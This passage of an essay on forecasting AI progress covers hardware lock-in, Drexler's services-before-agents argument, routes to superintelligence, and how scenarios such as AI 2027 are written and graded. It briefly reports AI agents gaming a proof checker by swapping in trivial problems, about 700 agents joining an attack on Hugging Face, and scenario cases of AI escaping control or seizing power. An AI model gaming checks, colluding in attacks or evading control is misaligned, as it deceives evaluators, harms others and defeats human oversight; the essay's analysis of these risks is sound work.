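Forecasters can stay out of most of this dispute, because it concerns whether markets choose badly. In the first version of Arthur's model, the winner is unpredictable even though the market makes no mistake. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur therefore doubted that economists could build accurate predictive models of such markets. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument still helps forecasters judge how long a lock-in will last, because it shows that someone with enough money who knows the alternative is better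 would break it. AI companies have the money, but they often cannot know which untried method will turn out best.

### Chips and checkable answers

Sara Hooker described a similar process in AI research in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software of its time, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers had worked out much of the theory of deep neural networks by the 1980s. Training them takes huge numbers of multiplications, most of which can run at the same time, but ordinary processors did only a few at once. Graphics processors, designed for video games, were good at doing many at once. In Hooker's example, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 for a network that learnt to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

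Chips and methods have reinforced each other since then. Chip makers design for the calculations today's networks use, and researchers prefer methods that run fast on the chips they have. All three of David's causes are present: chips, software and models have to work together, they improve with use, and data centres cost billions. Companies replace their chips every few years, so the chips alone would not preserve the pattern for long. But new chips have to run the existing software, much as new wagons had to fit the old track.

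It is harder to show that this lock-in does any harm. As with the Dvorak keyboard, nobody knows how well a neglected method would have done with the same investment, and a fair test might need chips that nobody has built. A company that believed strongly in such a method could pay for the chips, just as B's owner could pay the first buyers, but it would have to decide before anyone had tried the method on a large scale.

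Training has also affected the order in which abilities arrive. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks for reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, so AI systems became very good at code and mathematics early. Much of AI research consists of writing code, so companies could automate part of it while the same systems were still poor at many other jobs. Coding agents can then help build more checkable tasks for training the next coding agents, which may widen the gap between coding and other abilities.

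If the history of AI were rerun, AI would probably again become good at code and mathematics before research judgement, because a computer can check a proof more easily than a judgement about research. The order still has consequences. Companies have AI programmers that write more code than people can comfortably read, but not yet equally good AI reviewers. If the reviewers had come first, people could have used them to supervise the programmers from the beginning.

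### The order that Drexler expected

In 2019, Drexler claimed that broad AI services would come before powerful independent agents, and that small failures would come before large ones. He concluded that a later break in the trend, such as a dangerous self-improving agent, would happen in a world that already had strong AI tools for defence and oversight.

Drexler hedges the first claim by writing that superintelligent-level services "will (or readily could)" precede agents at that level. If every company chose to build agents first, the forecast that services "will" come first would be wrong, but "readily could" would still hold because it means only that developers have the option.

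Drexler supported the claim about failures with examples from the history of engineering. Physicists ran low-power nuclear chain reactions before anyone set off a nuclear explosion, and small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Image-recognition systems failed at reading handwritten digits before anyone put such systems into self-driving cars. By the time developers built anything very powerful, they would therefore have seen many smaller surprises and would know what kinds to expect.

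The claim about defence depends on the difference between what a system can do and how much power this gives it. Bostrom used "superpower" to mean an ability, such as hacking, in which one agent far exceeds the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler pointed out that nobody has a superpower if others have similar abilities. Strong defences would take deliberate work. Drexler proposed first having AI systems compete as attackers and defenders in simulations biased in the attackers' favour. People would then deploy the defences that won by a wide margin and keep watch for physical threats. Drexler was sketching a possible world, and left open how powerful countries would agree to it. The same report also allows for a less favourable path, in which one developer's private tools improve so quickly that everyone else falls far behind. That developer could then have a superpower even though services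 had come first.

### Services and agents since 2019

In 2019, separate AI systems translated text and played Go, and Drexler expected the range of services to grow as developers added more specialised systems. In his *Book Review* of Drexler's report on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander compared this to physical technology. A human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

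Alexander had three doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need common sense from many fields. Agents might also be easier to train than services, for instance because they could practise in simulated worlds. Finally, thinking well may require the kinds of choices agents make, such as what to read next or whose advice to seek. Alexander also expected pressure to build agents, because a system that only makes suggestions would achieve less than one that acts.

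Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, found it plausible that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before a single system surpassed humans at nearly everything. But Ngo doubted that difficult work divides neatly between services. Someone writing an essay about a complicated idea has to keep the whole idea in mind and revise it while writing, so one service can't easily do the understanding while another does the writing. If many services need the same abilities, it is also more efficient to put those abilities in one system. Ngo also thought that powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

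Large language models settled part of this argument in Ngo's favour, because one model can translate, write programs and discuss history. In 2023, Drexler acknowledged having expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and conceded that general agents might be easier to build than the 2019 report had suggested. Drexler still thought the services model fitted well in the abstract, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions.

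General models learnt about the world by predicting text, without acting in it, and developers mostly trained them to act later. This was not the route that Alexander had worried about, and in that sense services did come first. But developers can quickly turn a service into an agent when both use the same model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and by the end of the month a developer had published AutoGPT, a program that let the model set itself subtasks and try to carry them out. AutoGPT worked poorly, but developers could improve such agents by plugging in better models. By 2026, AI companies were selling general-purpose models as agents that could work through long tasks.

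This weakens Drexler's argument more than the order of events alone suggests. It depends on an interval in which people can use advanced services to prepare for advanced agents. That interval might last years if a company has to build a separate agent after its services are working, but weeks if the agent is the same model inside a different program.

Epoch AI's finding of no speed-up on WeirdML V2, the benchmark without outside tools, also gives a little support to Alexander's third doubt. The result fits the idea that AI systems now achieve much of what they do through their ability to act and gather information, but developers' training choices could also explain it.

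Drexler's picture could still prove right in a different form. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that general ability might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone, and called this "patchwork AGI". One agent might find the relevant documents, another analyse the figures, and a third check the conclusions. They proposed that such agents should trade in controlled markets, with audits and reputation records. This is close to comprehensive AI services, except that the services are now agents.

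Current groups of agents divide labour less than that. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation is often superficial, because developers commonly give one general model different instructions for different roles. Such a group benefits mainly from doing many things at once.

The lack of variety also matters for safety. Drexler argued that people could easily prevent AI systems from colluding if the systems had different knowledge and competing roles. Copies of one model may lack both. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's August investigation.

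### Small failures and defensive tools

The record to 2026 fits Drexler's claim that small failures come first, since AI agents have caused many incidents but no catastrophe. But this is weak evidence, because the record so far would look the same even if a catastrophe were to happen next year. The record would be better evidence if it showed people learning from each kind of failure and preventing larger versions of it.

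Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheating agents or stop the experiment. Paglieri and colleagues thought such powers could have contained the cheating.

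The failure was small and gave a clear warning, but fixing the proof checker would remove only one way to cheat. Genewein and colleagues expect more such incidents, because evaluators design their checks for the behaviour they anticipate, and agents under strong pressure to succeed search for what the checks miss.

AI tools for defence have made more progress in computer security. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the widely used operating system. Each flaw would have let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. Attackers can use the same ability, so the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have it first.

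Suppose the owners of the affected computers need two months to install a set of repairs. If the developer uses a new model privately for three months before releasing it, most of the flaws will be fixed before outsiders can use the model to look for them. If the developer releases the same model on the first day, attackers have two months to exploit any of those same flaws they find.

Tools for overseeing AI are further behind, partly because of the order in which training has produced abilities. A program can test whether a repair to Linux works, but no program can reliably tell whether an AI system's research plan is wise or its explanation honest. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and expect it to get worse once systems exceed human ability, because people will no longer be able to compare the answers with their own. If a break happens in the next few years, AI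 tools will therefore probably be strong at finding software flaws but weaker at supervising AI, and Drexler's argument depends on both kinds of tools.

Secrecy could weaken the defences further. If a company keeps its best systems for internal research, a break inside that company happens while everyone else still has older tools. Governments could change this order by requiring early access for defenders, so the order is partly a political choice.

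### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AGI to systems that surpass large organisations of people. They expect work on all four to continue in parallel, and progress on one can help the others. The routes differ in how much they depend on earlier events:

| Route | What it needs first | What the order of events could change |
|---|---|---|
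| More computing power, larger models and more data | Money for chips and energy | How long the growth can last |
| A new method | A discovery that nobody can schedule | How much suitable hardware is waiting for it |
| Groups of cooperating agents | Many capable and affordable agents | Who controls the groups and under what rules |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems able to do research, and ways to judge the results | Whether one developer pulls far ahead of the others |

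The first route depends least on the order of events and is the only one with past data for fitting a forecast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. If spending stopped growing, the rate would fall to 4.5-fold. This route therefore depends on earlier AI services earning enough, or being expected to earn enough, to pay for the next generation of data centres.

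A new method is nearly impossible to forecast, but its effects depend heavily on when it arrives. At the rates above, the computing power that companies can buy grows 3.75-fold a year. If a method ran on existing chips, discovering it two years later would give it about 14 times as much computing power from the start. It could then cause a much larger jump, though defenders would also be better equipped. A method that needed a different kind of hardware, such as chips modelled on the brain's neurons, would benefit little from existing data centres and spread more slowly.

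Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to look harder for new methods if scaling stops working. Continued success with scaling may therefore delay the discovery of such methods, and more hardware would be available by the time they were found.

Groups of agents depend on the first route too, because cheaper computing power makes it possible to run millions of copies. They could also become the main route if individual models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues discuss the idea that models trained on human writing may be limited to human concepts. They doubt, for example, that a present-day model trained only on texts from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. Even if individual models are limited in this way, a large group might outperform any human organisation through speed and coordination.

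Agents in such groups might trade in a market with no central control, or a single AI manager might direct them all, since it could communicate with every member at once. Genewein and colleagues expect different forms to suit different situations. Early technical standards may matter here, as they did for typewriters, because an agent is more useful when it can work with the agents other people already have.

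Recursive improvement depends most on what came before. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three processes. AI systems can improve the code and chips for their successors, produce proofs, tools and data that later systems learn from, or divide work among themselves and reinvest the resources they save. The first process became possible early because training on problems with checkable answers had made AI systems good at programming. Without a reliable way to tell improvements from mistakes, all three would stall or go wrong.

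The first route also provides researchers for this one. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that improving chips at the historical pace now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. If spending didn't grow, this would take almost two years. Either is much faster than training that many human researchers, although the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

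The timing of this fourth route affects who holds power afterwards. If scaling continues for years before AI research is largely automated, several companies and governments may have similar systems by then. If one company automates its research early and keeps the results to itself, the others may be unable to catch up. The leading system could have the same abilities in both cases, but it would have what Bostrom called a superpower only in the second.

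## Writing branching scenarios and giving them probabilities

If one company automated its research and pulled ahead, its rivals and several governments would probably respond. A projected curve leaves these responses out. A forecaster writing a scenario has to decide who acts, in what order, and whether the events are compatible.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes how the AI Futures Project planned a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI systems outperform the best programmers. While writing it, the group realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it to an earlier part of the scenario, and also changed their policy priorities.

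The group recommends that writers ask at every step what happens next and whether everyone has already taken the actions that serve them best. A writer who describes a treaty, for example, should expect each country to look for ways around it. One reader objected that some leaders act on whims that no analysis of their interests would predict. The group accepts that people don't always act in their own interests, but wants writers to explain why when a character doesn't.

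### Period by period

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* chronologically, one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each player takes a role and pursues its goals, and on comments from more than 100 people.

In the story's 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a system, Agent-4, that makes its research 50 times faster. OpenBrain is unsure whether Agent-4 has the goals its developers intended, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it stops.

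The writers had no particular outcome in mind, and their first ending followed the race. They later added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The two endings share their earlier events, so readers can see how much depends on one decision. But the writers added the second ending because they wanted a hopeful one, so having two endings does not make them equally likely.

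### Combining uncertainties

A writer can also start with the main uncertainties and work out which combinations make sense. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for the five scenarios in *The future of AI* (July 2025). It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI agents can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI.

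Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. CFG removed sets containing pairs or triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it assumed that the United States and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI research had been automated. That rule alone removes a quarter of the sets. The team grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. The published scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates, and each has two endings.

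This method can turn up combinations that nobody would have thought of. But a set of answers describes a state of the world without the order of events that led to it. A world with both automated research and a treaty might have had either one first, and a treaty that came first could have governed how companies automated their research. CFG added the order by writing each scenario year by year. When two scenarios began alike, it gave them the same opening, up to the event that separated them.

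CFG also changed its projections to fit the stories. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario, "Plateau", and 3.5-fold in the fastest, "Take-off". In one ending, China invades Taiwan and growth falls below the trend because chips are scarce. In another, AI systems trying to consolidate their power push growth above the trend.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a similar method. For the first set of scenarios, in 2023, the team took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 coherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

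Neither organisation gives likelihoods, and readers can't work them out by counting scenarios. Giving each of CFG's five scenarios a 20% chance would be a mistake, because CFG left out worlds in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

### Trees of constraints

Another approach is to list the obstacles to advanced AI and ask what happens if each one holds. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018, in Japanese; English version 2023) uses six constraints to separate four outcomes. If machines can never act without human instructions, their abilities stay below the human level. If they can act independently but reach a limit before any of them can dominate, many interdependent agents form an "ecosystem" as hard to switch off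 as the power grid. If no such limit exists, treaties or deliberate design might still prevent domination. If they don't, a single system may take control.

Takahashi's other constraints include the energy and time needed to run computations and test new hardware, respectively, and the difficulty of predicting what rivals will do. In many prediction problems, each extra step ahead multiplies the necessary computation. A system with twice its rival's computing power might then predict only one step further, so a small lead should not be decisive. But Takahashi allows that a system that gains a large lead by chance could make it permanent if it acts before the others catch up, much as an early run of buyers can decide which technology wins in Arthur's model.

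Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (2025), by Zershaaneh Qureshi, uses a tree to describe how transformative AI could arrive by 2035. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The first branch depends on whether adding computing power runs into a serious bottleneck. Later branches depend on whether revenue from AI or automated research can keep progress going.

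Qureshi does not favour any of the paths. The probabilities below are invented to show how a tree works:

| Path | Does scaling stall? | What drives progress | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | More computing power | 12% |
| Dual Engine | No | More computing power and automated research | 20% |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Wider feedback, such as AI earnings that pay for more computing power | 12% |
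| New Spark | Yes | Automated research that maintains the current pace | 9% |
| New Engine | Yes | Automated research that speeds progress up | 9% |
| No transformative AI by 2035 by any of these paths | Either | | 38% |

Each figure is the product of the probabilities along its branches. If scaling has a 60% chance of stalling, and New Spark has a 15% chance once it does, New Spark's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.15, or 9%. The most likely path has only a 20% chance, but the five together have a 62% chance.

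Qureshi argues that having several plausible routes should make people more confident in short timelines. This is right if the routes can fail for different reasons. But New Spark, New Engine and Dual Engine all need AI systems that can do research, so one obstacle could block all three. Splitting one route into two also doesn't raise the total probability, because the two halves have to share the probability of the original.

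### Rain on the upper Ganges

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack, who led the work, separated what events had already determined from what was still open. In a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, he illustrated the determined part with heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days.

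Wack's team at Shell saw that two existing trends conflicted. Demand for oil was growing quickly, but some exporting countries would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more. The team concluded that a sharp price rise was coming, though its date was uncertain. The price roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974.

Anchor trends can serve as what Wack called predetermined elements in an AI scenario, but some fit that description much better than others. A half-built data centre will probably open even if investors lose interest. In CFG's "Plateau", an economic downturn makes new funding scarce, yet the largest training runs keep growing through mid-2026 because companies had already paid for the buildings. Longer time horizons depend on research that nobody has done yet, so even a steady trend in them is not predetermined. A writer can reasonably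 keep computing power similar in every branch for as long as construction takes and let it vary after that, but time horizons may need to vary from the start.

### Why a convincing story is usually wrong

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them likely and may not notice that the whole scenario probably won't happen.

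Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing but never more probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave a higher probability, although the combination could not happen without the break. The invasion gave people a reason for the break and made it easier to picture.

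The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger in its own work. People rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and writing a detailed scenario makes its events easier for the writer to imagine. Writers may also become more confident while still confused about parts of the story they glossed over.

A scenario can still be the best single guess. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of going one way and a 20% chance of going another, there are 32 possible paths. The most likely path has a 33% chance, and the five next most likely have 8% each. Someone who has to choose one path should choose the most likely, even though it will be wrong about two times out of three.

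An improbable scenario can also show a weakness in a plan. The AI Futures Project considers a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, such a law would not help OpenBrain's managers choose between losing control of Agent-4 and losing the race. People who fear that situation need a different policy, or at least an additional one. Success in a scenario is weaker evidence about a plan than failure, because a plan that works in one scenario may fail in the next. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. It is reasonable to require a blueprint, but submitting one does not guarantee that the builder gets the contract.

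Probabilities are awkward to include in a story, as in the AI Futures Project's example of the government taking over the AI companies "with 38% probability". Writers can instead put the numbers in a note at each branch point, giving the chance of each branch once the story has reached it. Readers who disagree with one number can then change it and recalculate the rest.

The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures and to reserve some probability for futures nobody has described. But a government that can afford only one of five precautions still has to judge which danger is most likely, and rough numbers make that judgement easier to challenge.

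### Writing in a break

Besides dating a break in a trend, the writer should state what triggers it, what people could notice first, and what AI services exist when it happens. CFG's "Plateau" covers all three.

The two endings depend on the result of a training run. At the start of 2027, progress has slowed, and a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on a run that uses a new training method and five times the computing power of any public model. In the first ending, the resulting agent is only slightly better, AI shares crash and investors leave. In the second, the agent works reliably over much longer periods, and the trend jumps.

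Investors notice the success, and shares in the leading chipmaker rise by 20%. Policymakers treat the success as an isolated event. Four months later, a company called OmniAI releases a comparable model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. By December, a group of researchers has removed the safeguards. The first success was a useful sign only if somebody used the four months after it to prepare.

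The damage depends on the services already in use. Software teams rely on coding agents, and some governments run AI models on their own computers, but hackers using the unrestricted model overwhelm the many small companies with weak defences. Stronger AI defence tools reach the market only in mid-2028, about six months after the safeguards failed. If they had come first, the same failure would have done less harm, as Drexler's argument about defences implies. Someone writing this scenario in December 2026 would also have to give the defenders better tools at the start, such as the AI that OpenAI has used to find flaws in Linux.

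### Slowing down on purpose

Governments and companies could also cause a break by deciding to slow down. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Even with the delay, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s.

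The group calls this scenario, subtitled "Plan A", "a recommendation, not a prediction". It therefore shows what a slowdown might involve, but not how likely one is. One reader pointed out a missing branch, in which the US government takes over the AI companies. Presidential candidates in the story propose increasingly dramatic measures, and the reader thought a takeover would be popular and had legal precedents. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) calls for competing scenarios based on other people's plans, because a plan that nobody has worked through in detail is more likely to contain an unnoticed contradiction.

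A much smaller slowdown has already begun. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. If a rival's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow by about 30% in those six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also proposes laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He opposes stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

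Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate, and compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and the promise to slowing down to 85. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a longer legal wait of 60 to 90 days.

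A scenario writer can estimate how much such waits would slow research. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did. Researchers can keep using the older model during a 14-day wait, doing work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose just under five days.

| Wait after each model | Delay per model | Delay over six models |
|---|---|---|
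| 14 days | 5 days | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 20 days | 4 months |
| 90 days | 30 days | 6 months |

Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. On these assumptions, Anthropic's own rule would delay the sixth by about a month, so a writer could treat it as a small adjustment to the trend. The proposed law would justify a separate branch, especially if it covered every leading company. The delay would also be longer if each model improved more on the one before, because researchers would lose more by using the old one.

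The writer then needs a probability for the slowdown. Suppose the writer gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if governments do, and thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will slow down. The overall chance is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Most forecasts the AI Futures Project has published since August assume that nobody slows down, so they correspond to the 50% in this example.

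Amodei objects to treating AI risk like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers and governments do. A scenario tree can reflect this by giving each branch its own chance of disaster. But the overall probability still depends on predicting people's choices, which may change if they read the forecast.

### Forecasts that change what happens

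Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance. The writers aimed for accuracy and said the scenario was not a recommendation, but readers could still act on it. A government alarmed by the race ending might restrict AI companies, and superintelligence would then arrive later than forecast. It could also arrive sooner, if a company that reads about rivals a few months behind hurries.

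A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of publishing a forecast. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of published probability lead to precautions that reduce the chance by 3 points. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 42%, making the forecast too high. Publishing 46% would lower it by about 14 points to 46%, making the forecast correct. For AI, nobody knows how strongly readers will respond, or even in which direction. The size of *AI 2027*'s readership does not show whether anyone made a different decision because of it.

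It is safer to publish a separate forecast for each branch, such as the date of superintelligence if no government intervenes. Readers' reactions can then change which branch happens without making any of the forecasts wrong. The drawback is that if a government does intervene, nobody will find out whether the date forecast for no intervention was right.

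## Grading scenarios and revising them

Forecasters can't grade a whole scenario as right or wrong until its last date has passed, but they can check its early claims sooner. If the early events happen behind schedule, forecasters can push back the dates of later ones too.

### From a story to a pace

The grader first looks for statements that could turn out false by a known date. "AI agents struggle to get widespread use" is hard to grade, because people disagree about what counts as widespread. A claim that the leading AI company will be worth $500 billion in June 2025 is easy. The grader then compares dates:

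pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took to reach it

A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, a $500 billion valuation came two months after that. OpenAI had it by October, after six months, so the pace for valuation was about a third.

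If reality has not yet reached the predicted value, the grader can find when the scenario passed the value that reality did reach. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. If the scenario's scores rose in a straight line, real progress was about 0.2 times as fast as the scenario predicted.

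A delay can sound smaller in months than as a pace. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found reality "roughly one month behind" the predictions for August. But August was only four months after publication, so four months of predicted progress took about five, a pace of 0.8. At that pace, events the scenario placed in January 2027 would happen around June of that year.

### The grade for 2025

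On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note raising the estimate to about 75%, based on newer data. Revenue was slightly ahead: OpenAI was making about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, while benchmark scores, valuation and uplift were behind.

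Uplift received a low grade partly because the forecasters revised their starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, came out after the scenario did. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning. Uplift had therefore barely advanced along the scenario's timeline, even though AI tools had improved during the year.

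The grade for the time horizon depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the forecasters' published line, but that line contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates. The second comparison is a better test of the model, but readers had seen only the published line, so the first is fairer to them.

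The overall pace also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight, in three further categories, had a pace of 50%, the average would be 73% over predictions but 63% over the four categories. In the real grading, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much of it companies will have. That is a good reason, but outsiders can't tell whether they chose this method before seeing the results.

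The choice moves the forecast by a year or more. *AI 2027* has the takeoff, the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence, lasting through 2027. If the pace since April 2025 stays constant, the dates become:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

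A constant pace is a strong assumption. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the takeoff projected at a 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August they graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that they had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. This kept the grade current but also removed one of the scenario's clearest misses. Grading the same full list each time would show how much of the rise came from faster progress.

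The forecasters judged that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace. They found the race between American companies closer than predicted, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine. By August they also called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because China had apparently not merged its AI projects. One reader pointed out that until something goes wrong, nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether its AI systems are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended.

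Most of the team had expected a pace below 1. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Events could therefore progress more slowly than in the scenario without contradicting the team's forecasts.

### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It went year by year from 2022 to 2026, so nearly all of it can now be checked. Alexander assesses it in his introduction to *AI 2027*. The scenario placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and expert-level AI play at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. It also included a surge of AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander thought the rest could pass for a slightly garbled history of those years.

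For the two dated errors, the pace was between 2 and 3, so Kokotajlo had predicted much slower progress than occurred. These errors are weak evidence of the scenario's average pace, since Alexander listed them because they were errors. Alexander was also assessing a colleague.

The 2021 scenario still deserves more credit than the first year of *AI 2027*, because few people in 2021 expected chatbots to matter so much, and many people who followed AI in 2025 already expected better coding agents. But the 2021 scenario ends before AI takes over AI research, so its success is weak evidence about the later part of *AI 2027*.

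### Three revisions in 2026

Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, and the forecasters' dates moved later again during 2025. In 2026 they moved earlier three times:

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 | AC from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster |
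| 16 August | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | New anchors and small adjustments |
| 10 November | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The November row uses a different milestone. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. An Automated Coder (AC) only has to replace the software engineers.

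In April, the AI Futures Project switched to METR's larger task suite and added three new models. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which saves 15 months over ten doublings. Others can check these changes against METR's data. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon required for an AC from three years to one, but that change reflected how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed, so others cannot check it in the same way.

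The forecasters described August as a month of little change, although Kokotajlo's date moved by more than half a year. The new grading of *AI 2027* accounted for only one month of that shift. Lifland chose a later date than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. The same adjustment had helped with the *AI 2027* model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when Lifland's own median was 2030.

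In November, by contrast, AI progress looked faster than expected. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### What the November revision depends on

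Lifland and colleagues used a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. They based it on METR's main estimate that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. METR would not have been surprised if progress had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast. If AI caused the same 80% of the extra speed in those cases, its speed-up would be 1.2-fold or 2.6-fold.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up in research from AI put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reached that speed-up around April 2027. Reality had therefore covered 24 months of the story in 19, about 1.3 times the scenario's pace, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 times in August. Both grades can be right, because the August grade averaged many measures and the November grade used only AI's effect on research. In February, that effect had been one of the measures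 furthest behind the scenario.

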